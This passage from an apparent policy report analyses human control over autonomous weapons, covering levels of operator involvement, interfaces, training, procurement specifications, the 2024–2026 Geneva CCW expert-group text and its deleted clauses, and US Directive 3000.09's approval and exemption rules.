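The distinction between L1 and L5 depends on whether the operator chose the specific targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss missiles that a crew fires together at a particular line of enemy tanks. This counts as L1 because the crew chose those tanks, even though the missiles coordinate in flight so that no two hit the same one. The British Brimstone missile can instead search a "kill box" for targets. Its operator has reason to believe that the box contains valid targets but does not choose among them. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception for this mode.

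They point out that an early Brimstone, which could only work autonomously, did not meet the rules of engagement for Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for laser guidance so that a person could select the target. This shows that an air force can demand and obtain L1 for an offensive weapon. It is weaker evidence that the autonomous mode is unacceptable everywhere, because rules of engagement are written for a particular campaign.

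The five levels rank the division of labour, but the quality of control also depends on time and information. They place an officer with twenty seconds to approve a target (L3) above a crew that releases a weapon for a short time over a stretch of sea it has just searched (L5), even if the crew has more real control. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly allow for this with their exception for very tight limits, but they leave open how tight the limits must be. Their scheme also requires states to negotiate over specific types and models of weapon, which is likely to revive some of the arguments about definitions that a focus on the human role was supposed to avoid.

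### The frigate and the tank

In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer contrasts a frigate's missile defence with a tank's gun. Under these rules, the frigate's system qualifies for L4 because it is purely defensive, so it may fire by itself while the crew supervises.

The crew's power to override may be of little use when a missile is seconds away, and Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that some defensive functions may be too fast for people to follow. The crew therefore controls the system mostly through limits on the weapon and its surroundings, and its most important decision is when to switch on the autonomous mode. If the frigate sailed into a busy strait under an airline route, the same system would need stricter limits or closer supervision.

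By contrast, the targets of the tank in the city may include people. Many targets appear without warning, and civilians live all around. A target profile cannot show that someone is about to surrender, and the crew cannot empty the city. Nearly all the protection must therefore come from human interaction with the system, so the rules require L1 or L2. The software may find and track possible targets, but the gunner must choose among them and needs enough time and a good enough view to do so.

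This is slightly stricter than Sauer's own demand that a person who understands the situation trigger every shell. A gunner at L3 would also trigger every shell, after approving a target the program had picked. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not allow L3 for targets of opportunity in a city.

The same tank may carry an active protection system, which automatically shoots at incoming anti-tank rockets and which the crew can turn off. Because this system is purely defensive, it could qualify for L4 in the same street where the gun needs L1 or L2. Only rules attached to individual functions, rather than to the whole tank, can handle this difference. However, the exception for defensive systems depends only on their purpose. An interceptor that explodes beside a crowded pavement could kill passers-by, so the presence of civilians should matter at L4 too.

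### Interfaces and the power to stop

Operators can exercise only as much control as their equipment allows. In 1988, for instance, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after a confusing display led them to think it was descending towards them. According to Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an interface should let operators monitor the system's status (observability), understand how it behaves (predictability) and influence it (directability).

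Puscas reports that many specialists think simple displays hide a system's complexity from its users without reducing it. An operator who sees only an icon labelled "enemy vehicle" cannot tell whether the software is wrong. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want operators to have access to the information behind the machine's conclusion. An interface can also show how accurate its information is likely to be, and one researcher Puscas interviewed suggested that a system should be able to signal that it has no answer.

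Researchers disagree about how much the machine must explain. Amoroso and Tamburrini require it to give reasons for its suggestions in terms a person can understand, and they consider weapons that cannot do so incompatible with meaningful control. When they wrote, this requirement would have excluded most systems built on deep neural networks. Boulanin and colleagues hold that users need not know a weapon's inner workings if they can predict what it will do in the circumstances, although shallow knowledge is a handicap when something fails.

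The second standard is easier to test, because trainers can show operators a situation, ask them to predict what the system will do and compare their predictions with what happens. Explanations are still useful in reviews after an attack. Puscas thinks real-time information about the system's actions is arguably more valuable during an attack, and she warns that explanation tools can add complications.

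A requirement that an operator be able to stop a weapon should also specify the delay on the communications link, the last moment at which the operator can cancel, and what the weapon does if it loses contact. Otherwise, a stop button could satisfy the rule even if the command arrives after impact. If a weapon loses contact when it is about to attack, abandoning the attack is usually the safer default, although doing so on a ship under attack would let an enemy disable the ship's defences by jamming its communications.

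Decision-support software also needs to let its users overrule it. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) give the example of a doctor who disputes a program's diagnosis. The doctor must be able to change the diagnosis, and the change must take effect. Likewise, when an officer rejects a target, the software should remove it from the list, so that the next shift is not shown the target again without being told it was rejected.

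### Training and trials

Training has to cover more than the system's controls. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, recommends that operators learn how the system works in its intended surroundings, what its limits are, when to scrutinise it more closely and how to handle unusual cases. He warns that without such training, the system is in effect fully automated, whatever formal powers the crew has. Skills also fade without practice, so training has to continue throughout an operator's service.

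Systems that keep learning make this harder, because operators' understanding of how a system behaves becomes outdated when the system changes. According to Puscas, a system may also learn differently in the field than it did during training, so a crew trained on an earlier version may trust the system for reasons that no longer hold. A requirement could limit changes during operations, or oblige the armed forces to retrain crews after any update that alters how the system selects targets. Even good training does not remove the limits of human attention. Puscas concludes that operators who spend long periods on repetitive supervision will make more mistakes, and that they need meaningful tasks to keep them involved.

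Tests of the machine alone cannot show whether its operators can do their part. Boulanin and colleagues recommend that the people who will operate the weapon try it out before deployment. These user trials can show whether operators understand the display, stay involved and intervene successfully, and the results may lead designers to change how much control operators have. To be informative, a trial should include tired crews, poor communication links and an opponent who tries to deceive the sensors. Engineers still cannot test every situation, which is one reason to also limit the weapon's area of operation and running time.

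### A worked example: the size of a search

The following example is invented. A weapon searches an area for a type of military truck. In each square kilometre, an average of 0.5 civilian vehicles that resemble the truck appear every hour, and the weapon wrongly accepts 1 per cent of them as targets. The expected number of errors is:

*0.5 × area in square kilometres × hours × 0.01*

| Search | Similar civilian vehicles | Expected errors | Chance of at least one error |
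|---|---|---|---|
| 20 square kilometres for half an hour | 5 | 0.05 | About 5% |
| 200 square kilometres for five hours | 500 | 5 | More than 99% |

The weapon is equally accurate in both cases. The planners have made the area ten times larger and the search ten times longer, so the expected errors rise a hundredfold. To bring the larger search back to 0.05 expected errors by technical means alone, engineers would have to reduce the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

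Suppose the planners also cap the number of engagements at one, after which the weapon must wait for a person to authorise another. In the larger search, the weapon can now attack at most one civilian vehicle, instead of five on average. But if there are no real targets in the area, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is still more than 99 per cent. If it would also find one real target on average, its single engagement would still hit a civilian vehicle about five times in six. The cap limits the harm but does little to prevent the first mistake. It also gives someone a chance to check what the weapon has hit, but this helps only if they do so before authorising another engagement.

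The percentages in the table are calculated as if errors were independent, but software that mistakes one delivery van for a military truck will probably mistake the whole fleet. Traffic varies with the time of day, and the 1 per cent figure may come from tests in better weather or against an enemy who was not using civilian vehicles as cover. The model counts vehicles, not the people in them, and excludes bystanders near a correctly identified target. It also omits military advantage, so a low figure cannot show that an attack is proportionate. An operator who caught 90 per cent of the errors would reduce five errors to 0.5, but there would need to be evidence that operators catch that many.

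### From principle to specification

A supplier's promise of a 1 per cent error rate means little until the buyer specifies the area, the duration and the kind of traffic. Buyers settle these details during procurement, the process by which armed forces acquire equipment. In a notice for an event at the Geneva talks, SIPRI (2026) described procurement as the phase in which human-machine interaction requirements are specified.

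In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) divide procurement into six phases. The armed forces assess what they need, specify technical requirements, invite offers, select a supplier, manage the contract and delivery, and review the result. The second phase is especially important for human control, which may be hard to add to a finished product. Before inviting offers, the buyer should write requirements that are "explicit, testable and contractable". Goussac and Boulanin want states to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test methods.

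If the principle is that an operator must be able to stop an attack, a specification might require that a trained operator supervising two weapons can cancel an attack up to five seconds before impact in 99 out of 100 trials, with the usual delay on the link. It might also require the weapon to abandon the attack if it loses contact for more than two seconds. These figures are also invented, and an expert might consider them too lax. But the buyer can test a product against them with real crews and refuse it if it fails, which is hard to do with the principle alone.

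The contract then determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable if the system fails. It can require the supplier to hand over the documents that lawyers need for a legal review. Goussac and Boulanin insist that states should also have their own means of checking a supplier's claims, through in-house experts or outside evaluators they trust. In November 2025, Britain began piloting the AI Model Arena, which measures models against the defence ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Such tests can check a model's error rate, but they do not replace trials with the people who will use the model.

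Interaction requirements are harder to set when procurement is fast. In Ukraine, the state-led initiative Brave1 runs an online marketplace where military units can buy more than 1,000 products directly. Products must reportedly pass a legal and ethical review, but few details are public. A unit that buys this way gets its equipment quickly but probably has less say over the interface than a ministry that writes its own specification. Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how states apply their commitments on responsible AI in faster procurement, so their report is more useful for identifying what contracts could contain than for establishing current practice.

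Software updates are a further difficulty. Traditional procurement assumes a finished product that the buyer tests and accepts once, but AI suppliers may change their models every few weeks or months. Goussac and Boulanin suggest that contracts provide for repeated assessment as a system changes. Otherwise a crew could pass its trials with one version and go into combat with another.

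## What states agreed in Geneva from 2024 to 2026

An army can cap the number of targets its weapon attacks, but it has no international duty to do so unless states agree on one. From 2024 to 2026, the CCW's expert group (GGE) tried to word such limits in a way every party could accept. It agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and on a requirement for control and human judgement, but removed several of the most concrete limits in its final week.

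### How the text developed

In 2023 the treaty's parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This mandate let governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one work on the same draft. The group met for ten days a year under Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador. At its second session in 2024 he introduced a "rolling text", which he kept revising as delegations commented. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that in September 2025 delegations discussed his new version of the opening section on a Thursday and a different wording from the ICRC the next day.

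GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, begins with the understanding that no part has consensus until the whole text does. Delegations had accepted its wording only provisionally, and any of them could reopen a clause. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four later documents: a rolling text of 5 June 2026, a draft report of 7 July, a revised draft of 3 September and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The official date of adoption is 4 September. The chair stopped the clock that day so that talks could continue into the night, and according to Human Rights Watch they ended in the early hours of 5 September.

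The Dutch foreign minister then announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). All 128 parties to the CCW are included in that figure because consensus means that no party objected, so they may not all support every clause.

### Which weapons the text covers

The December text characterized a LAWS as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon counted as a LAWS even if an operator had set the parameters of its targets, or if its users could also use it without killing anyone.

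Paragraph 25 of the final report changed this wording. The lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the new version in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes death, without intervention by an operator.

Sari doubts In den Bosch's view that "operating together" meant much the same as "functionally integrated". An integrated component is one the weapon needs to work, as a missile needs its launcher. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not integrated, because the battery can fire without it, but the two might well operate together. In a networked force, the sensor that detects a target, the software that confirms it and the launcher that fires may also differ from one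 attack to the next. Read literally, paragraph 25 could make equipment part of a LAWS, and so subject to legal review, merely because it can feed information to an autonomous weapon. Sari finds it unclear whether states intended this.

Shortly before adoption, the chair read out how the group understood the paragraph. The United Nations transcript comes from speech-recognition software, so its exact wording is uncertain, but the substance is clear. Whether a system counts as a LAWS depends on what it can do, not on its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and did not adopt them. By this test, a Patriot battery with an auto-fire mode would count as a LAWS even while its crew fires manually, so its status would no longer depend on which mode is in use. The crew could still use auto-fire mode, but the clauses on human control would apply to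 it.

The chair also distinguished between targets chosen by people and those chosen by a machine. If personnel single out a particular formation, they have determined a "specific group of targets" themselves. If they specify only a category and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system falls within the characterization. Missiles that a crew fires at one chosen line of tanks would therefore probably fall outside it, while a Brimstone missile searching a kill box would fall inside.

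The agreed elements mostly exclude decision-support software. SIPRI made this point about the rolling text, and the final wording changes it only slightly. Software that feeds a weapon able to complete the attack by itself might count as a component, but a program that recommends targets to an officer, who then orders the strike, does not. The elements therefore do not regulate the approval of machine-made target lists, even when the approving officer knows very little.

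### Two prohibitions that disappeared

Several prohibitions in the December text repeat existing law. States may not use LAWS that cause superfluous injury, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with IHL, and they may not direct LAWS at civilians or civilian objects. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version keeps restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law.

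The final report omits two further clauses that were in the June text, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21. One prohibited the use of LAWS whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". On 2 September Israel asked to keep only the word "limited". It argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm, based on the information available before an attack, but does not require the weapon's effects to be foreseen for its use to be lawful. The United States objected that the clause duplicated another one, under which states may use LAWS only in accordance with the law. Austria said it could not understand the objections, since the clause had been in the text for a long time without being challenged and, in its view, fully reflected existing law.

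The Israeli and American objections are hard to reconcile, because the clause could not both duplicate existing law and go beyond it. Repeating existing law would also have been harmless. Israel has some support in the First Additional Protocol, which prohibits means of attack whose effects an attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires, but does not mention anticipating those effects. However, the proportionality rule depends on the harm an attacker expects, and an attacker cannot form that expectation if a weapon's effects are unforeseeable. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had listed the clause among those that states had to retain, because it put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

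Under the other lost clause, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, apart from small numbers for training and developing countermeasures. Some doubts about the clause were technical. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine asked whether it was meant to match the "never under any circumstances" obligations in treaties on weapons of mass destruction. If so, it said, states should copy that wording, and if not, they were creating a new standard whose limits needed more thought. Australia could accept the clause if later negotiations spelled out how it would work, including the exceptions for countermeasures.

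### The measures for human control

The central sentence of the December text states that LAWS need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that their use and effects comply with international law. The text lists measures that states "should" take to ensure this, which is weaker than the "must" used elsewhere in the text.

The measure on command places LAWS under a responsible chain of command and control. A human has to assess the legal obligations, especially regarding the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. But the measure does not require a separate assessment of each attack, so it leaves open the old question of whether control means a decision on every attack.

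Another measure requires that the people responsible for a LAWS can adequately anticipate and control its effects. To achieve this, states would limit the weapon's autonomous operation by type of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. Planners would set these limits before launch.

A third measure protects those choices by barring the system from significantly modifying its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation. A munition permitted to search one valley for ten minutes could not extend its search to the next valley on its own. The word "significantly" allows small adjustments, though the text does not specify how small.

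Under the deactivation measure, states should ensure that people can switch a LAWS off in time "and/or" that it contains a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can recall could satisfy the measure with a timer that deactivates it. The timer would end a long search, but it would not let an operator stop an attack on a bus that they can see on a screen.

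The last measure in the December list confines LAWS to a defined perimeter and to military objects. By July the restriction to military objects was gone. The ICRC wanted to restore it as a limit to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and lose that status when they get off, but a tank's status seldom changes between launch and impact. The ICRC also proposed a ban on developing or using LAWS that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded and surrendering soldiers. Neither proposal appears in Human Rights Watch's summary of the adopted report.

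The table sets the December measures beside what later accounts report.

| Subject | December 2025 text | What accounts of later versions report |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | A human assesses legal obligations, with due regard for ethics | Human Rights Watch reports that the reference to ethics has gone |
| Target types, duration and area | States limit them | No reported deletion |
| Number of engagements | States limit it | 한겨레21 reports that it has gone |
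| Changes by the system | No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | 한겨레21 reports that it has gone, and France regards it as missing |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, a built-in mechanism, or both | No reported deletion |
| Military objects only | States restrict use to them | The ICRC reports that it had gone by July |

Negotiators most likely cut paragraph 36(d), a clause on mission parameters, in the last hours of the talks. On the evening of adoption, Türkiye referred to the clause as though it were still in the text, which seems to contradict the entry on changes by the system. But Türkiye spoke before the final round of talks, about the paragraphs agreed up to then. A week later, France listed limits on changes to mission parameters among the elements the report lacked, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting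 Parties*, a transcript of the September preparatory meeting.

The loss of the cap on engagements also matters because a cap limits the harm from repeated errors. Armies can still set one, but the agreed elements do not call for it.

The group also dropped a clause that would have required a review whenever further development or modification had a significant impact on how a LAWS identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This was one of the more practical clauses in the draft, given how often suppliers update AI models. Ukraine defended it as a safeguard distinct from the review of new weapons. Britain wanted to change the threshold to "material impact", a standard more familiar to the lawyers who carry out reviews. The United States said after adoption that the group had needed more time to settle when and how states should review modifications.

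### "Control and human judgement"

The order of the words also caused a dispute. The June text called for "human judgement and control", while the final report has "control and human judgement". According to 한겨레21, "human control" disappeared because of the United States and others. Australia and the United States had already resisted the phrase in 2019.

Definitions that Pakistan had offered in September 2025 help explain the difference. Pakistan defined human judgement as answering the legal questions of whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. It defined human control as the ability to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. In "human judgement and control", the word "human" naturally applies to both nouns. Portugal, Pakistan and others worried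 that in the new order "control" could include control by a machine without human involvement. According to a UN transcript, one delegation also wanted to keep "human control" because courts would need it to determine who was responsible if an autonomous weapon caused a war crime.

How much was lost depends on the sentences around the phrase. At the preparatory meeting, France said the report reaffirms that humans exercise control over autonomous systems, and Italy said it recognises control exercised directly or indirectly. If the report does say this, the worry about purely mechanical control is probably exaggerated. The word "indirectly" matters more in practice because it allows for a crew that controls a weapon only through limits set in advance, yet the group had just removed two of the most specific limits.

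### Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

The July draft required LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. None of these terms appears in the final report, according to 한겨레21 and Human Rights Watch. Brazil complained that every earlier version of the rolling text had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability, but the December version contains none of these words. They had been added recently, or perhaps restored, which may have made them easier to remove.

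Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as explainability and traceability were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham answered the next day with definitions. Predictability would mean reliably anticipating a system's outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use. Traceability would mean recording and preserving its inputs, outputs and actions so that investigators can reconstruct them. Explainability would mean understanding those inputs, outputs and actions.

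Even delegations that supported the idea disagreed about the terms. Britain pointed out that engineers normally use "traceable" to mean that someone can reconstruct a system's history, including its data and the logic behind its outputs, not that someone can trace an attack back to a responsible commander. Britain thought that "explainability" alone would be clearer. Australia wanted a qualifier such as "adequately", because a weapon need only be predictable enough to inform human judgement.

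Türkiye argued that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for learning systems. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability. This exchange suggests that a qualifier, which Singapore and France supported, could have answered part of the objection, but all the terms were removed. Italy had defended traceability and explainability as safeguards that help the people responsible for a system detect bias and prevent unintended engagements. Moon Ah-young of the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who followed the session in Geneva, said that investigators would now have less information after an accident.

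Some related duties probably remain. The December text required states to use testing and training to make sure that people in the chain of command understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. It also called for understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the final report's risk measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances. A legal adviser could argue that nobody can understand the effects of an unpredictable weapon, but the July draft made that argument unnecessary by stating the requirement outright.

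The testing clause also lost detail. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted "realistic" simulations, since a system that performs well in easy conditions may fail in combat. Britain asked whether simulations were always necessary if a state could establish the expected performance by other means. France later listed the technical characteristics of tests among the subjects the report did not cover.

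### Design, development and the applicable law

The December text applied international humanitarian law to "the development and use of LAWS". Its section on prohibitions and control ended by requiring states to take everything listed there into account in design, development and use. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version does not refer to design and development, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions.

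The deletion makes it harder to argue that states have agreed to build human control into a weapon from the start. Design choices are still relevant to lawful use, and the final report's chair says it includes measures for various stages of a weapon's life. But Cuba regretted that the report does not require meaningful human judgement and control throughout the life cycle. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity, or oblige states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. India also warned against impeding research and peaceful uses. These concerns also bear on civilian AI, although the text deals only with weapons.

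Accounts differ on which law the human role is meant to uphold. The December version referred to "international law, in particular IHL". Human Rights Watch reports that the final version narrows this to IHL alone. But Brazil and In den Bosch, in separate speeches at the preparatory meeting, both described control and human judgement as a means of complying with international law applicable in armed conflict. Since both used the same phrase, the clause on the human role probably does too. This wording is narrower than the December version but arguably wider than IHL, because parts of human rights law continue to apply during war.

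On either account, the clause is of little use outside armed conflict. The ICRC had warned that police forces might adopt autonomous weapons designed to attack people. Human rights law generally allows police to use lethal force only as a last resort, and it would be very difficult for them to meet that requirement with a weapon that acts on a target profile.

### What governments put on record

Türkiye joined the consensus with reservations. It understood the references to control and human judgement as neither creating a legal standard beyond existing IHL nor requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It took the word "must" in the text to reflect existing obligations that apply to each state only as far as that state has accepted them. Türkiye is not a party to the First Additional Protocol, so it did not want the clause on legal reviews to impose the protocol's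 review duty indirectly. It also opposed treating the work as a step towards a binding instrument.

Other states can read the text differently, but parts of Türkiye's reading are hard to dispute. Even the stronger December draft did not require constant direct control, since most of its measures apply before launch. The elements are also not binding, so they cannot create legal duties by themselves. The claim that the text adds nothing is more doubtful, because by accepting specific measures, states have given critics a common list to judge them by.

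Russia accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with IHL but wanted each state to decide on the forms and methods of that control. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that LAWS could reduce the harm of war. The United States was more positive about the text than Russia. It praised the characterization, which the group had struggled for years to produce, and the paragraphs explaining how control and human judgement relate to each other and to compliance with IHL.

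Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations, because a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had disappeared. It still valued the common ground and wanted to negotiate on that basis. Mexico regretted that the text did not define human judgement and control more clearly or include firmer provisions on traceability, accountability and bias. Germany judged the text an excellent result given how far apart governments had been.

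Both assessments are reasonable. The final report contains less than the December or July drafts, but states never fully agreed on those drafts, and the missing clauses are the ones on which they still disagreed. The report is also the first from these talks to combine an agreed characterization of LAWS with specific measures. It goes further than the 2019 guiding principles, which left the human role almost entirely undefined.

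Campaigners had wanted much more. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued that people can bear meaningful responsibility only if they have meaningful human control over weapons. In *Box IV* (2026), its statement on the section about reviews, testing and training, the campaign asked states to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations", which imply that the measures are not themselves obligations. The campaign wanted a treaty to make them binding.

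### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference consider and endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore circulated a paper with options, and governments had taken several positions by the preparatory meeting.

Brazil wanted a new, legally binding protocol to the convention and considered another round of discussion alone unacceptable. Austria, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and others also called for a mandate to negotiate. Panama proposed cutting the annual meetings to five days at most if states only renewed the old mandate, since the group would be repeating itself. Switzerland aimed for a binding instrument but was open to combining binding rules with political commitments.

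The United States suggested a multi-year mandate with more sessions and with subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also wanted states to exchange information voluntarily on how they apply the law. India wanted structured deliberations and a place to discuss how governments implement the agreed elements. Russia thought the group should remain a forum for discussion.

Singapore said that many would see a legally binding instrument as the gold standard, but that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use LAWS did not join. Supporters of a treaty can reply that a protocol can set a standard that later influences states outside it, but this argument is less convincing for a weapon that major militaries consider important.

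Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Human Rights Watch put the total after the September session at 76, including 70 parties, a majority of the membership. In November, midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. These figures do not form a single series, because the statement by the 42 called for "an instrument" without specifying its legal force, while the 98 supported a binding one.

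The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote. In December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/62 on LAWS by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against it. The resolution led to consultations in New York but could not oblige any state to negotiate. Russia and South Africa disagreed about a treaty, but in September 2026 both warned against moving the talks out of the CCW. India and South Korea were also concerned that parallel processes would produce competing rules.

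The majority in the CCW could not overcome the American and Russian opposition that Jurist reported. On 20 November the conference decided to have the group continue drafting a regulatory text until 2028, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The conference left it to the group to recommend whether the text should be legally binding.

The group now has to draft an instrument and not only its elements, which goes beyond renewing the talks. Delegations can argue over whether to restore the deleted clauses on engagements, mission parameters and predictability. But if the group keeps working by consensus, the governments that refused a binding mandate in 2026 can block a recommendation for a binding text in 2028.

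## How national policies specify human involvement

The text that states adopted in Geneva is not binding, so what a person must do before or during an attack still depends mostly on national policy. Some governments publish much more of their policy than others. The United States has a public procedure for approving autonomous weapons, while China and Russia have mostly released papers written for diplomats. These documents show what governments will commit to openly, which may differ from what their forces do.

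### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States sets out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), no other country had published as detailed a policy. In January 2023 the department replaced the 2012 version with the one discussed here, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

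The central rule of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision kept this phrase and again left it undefined. The US government had partly explained the phrase in a paper for the Geneva talks in August 2018, arguing that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon, so no fixed level would suit them all.

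The same paper explains why the United States prefers "judgment" to "control". It describes an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but exercises hardly any judgment, pressing a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike. Conversely, a commander may think hard about where, when and why to release a loitering munition but be unable to call it back. Pakistan later drew much the same distinction in Geneva.

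The directive requires some control, such as clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off. But it does not require that an operator be able to override every autonomous weapon, so a weapon that nobody can stop after launch could still qualify for approval.

In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human operator had always been in the loop under the directive. The 2023 text does not require this, and much of it sets out how to approve weapons that can attack without a human in the loop.

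### How a weapon gets approved

Officials first have to classify the weapon. It is semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank, as in the chair's reading of the Geneva text.

More importantly, the Geneva text classifies a system by what it can do, whereas the directive classifies it by how the department intends to use it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, notes that some weapons capable of acting autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts their use. The Geneva text would probably classify them as autonomous. American commanders need approval to use such a weapon autonomously, but that restriction is an order, which is easier to change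 in wartime than hardware is.

Every weapon under the directive, whether autonomous or semi-autonomous, must meet its design and testing rules. The interface must report the system's status and make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The weapon must finish its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. These limits resemble the Geneva measures on duration and area, but the directive does not require a cap on the number of engagements.

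Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly. After later software changes, further tests must check that critical safety features still work. The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and clarifies that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. It sets no maximum error rate, so the people who want the weapon decide what level is acceptable.

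Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them, unless an exemption applies. The first reviewers are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for appropriate judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A plan is enough at the first review, but by the second the developers must have demonstrated that the interface, doctrine and training let people exercise judgement. Since 2023 a working group has collected information for the reviewers. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who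 presented the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it did not change the approval requirements.

The United States requires new approval for a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those officials approved. Someone has to decide what counts as substantial, and frequent small updates could add up to a large change without any one of them triggering a review. Even so, the United States applies to its own forces a version of the modification rule that the Geneva group dropped.

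### Exemptions, waivers and exclusions

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review. The table shows how the directive's tests would apply to weapons like those already discussed if the American armed forces were acquiring them.

| Weapon and intended use | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| Missiles fired at a formation of tanks that the crew has chosen | Semi-autonomous, so exempt |
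| A supervised missile defence on a crewed frigate | Autonomous but exempt, as local defence against sudden or massed attacks |
| A supervised system that defends an uncrewed vessel on deployment | Autonomous but exempt |
| A system that disables enemy drones with non-lethal, non-kinetic means such as jamming | Autonomous but exempt |
| A loitering munition that searches an area for radars | Senior review |
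| An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets | Senior review, even if it is defensive and supervised |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | Outside the directive, unless it is part of a weapon system |

The defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, but that equipment may have people inside. A system protecting an uncrewed boat might fire at a speedboat with people aboard, and skipping the review is harder to justify when the defended vessel has no crew. The supervisor is supposed to be able to end the engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", so the safeguard depends largely on that person's attention.

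In cases of urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or say when a waiver expires. The rules on design and testing still apply under a waiver, but the officials no longer have to verify that the weapon meets them before troops use it. Developers are also most likely to cut tests short in urgent programmes. Human Rights Watch criticised the 2023 revision of the directive for keeping such waivers and for leaving key terms ambiguous.

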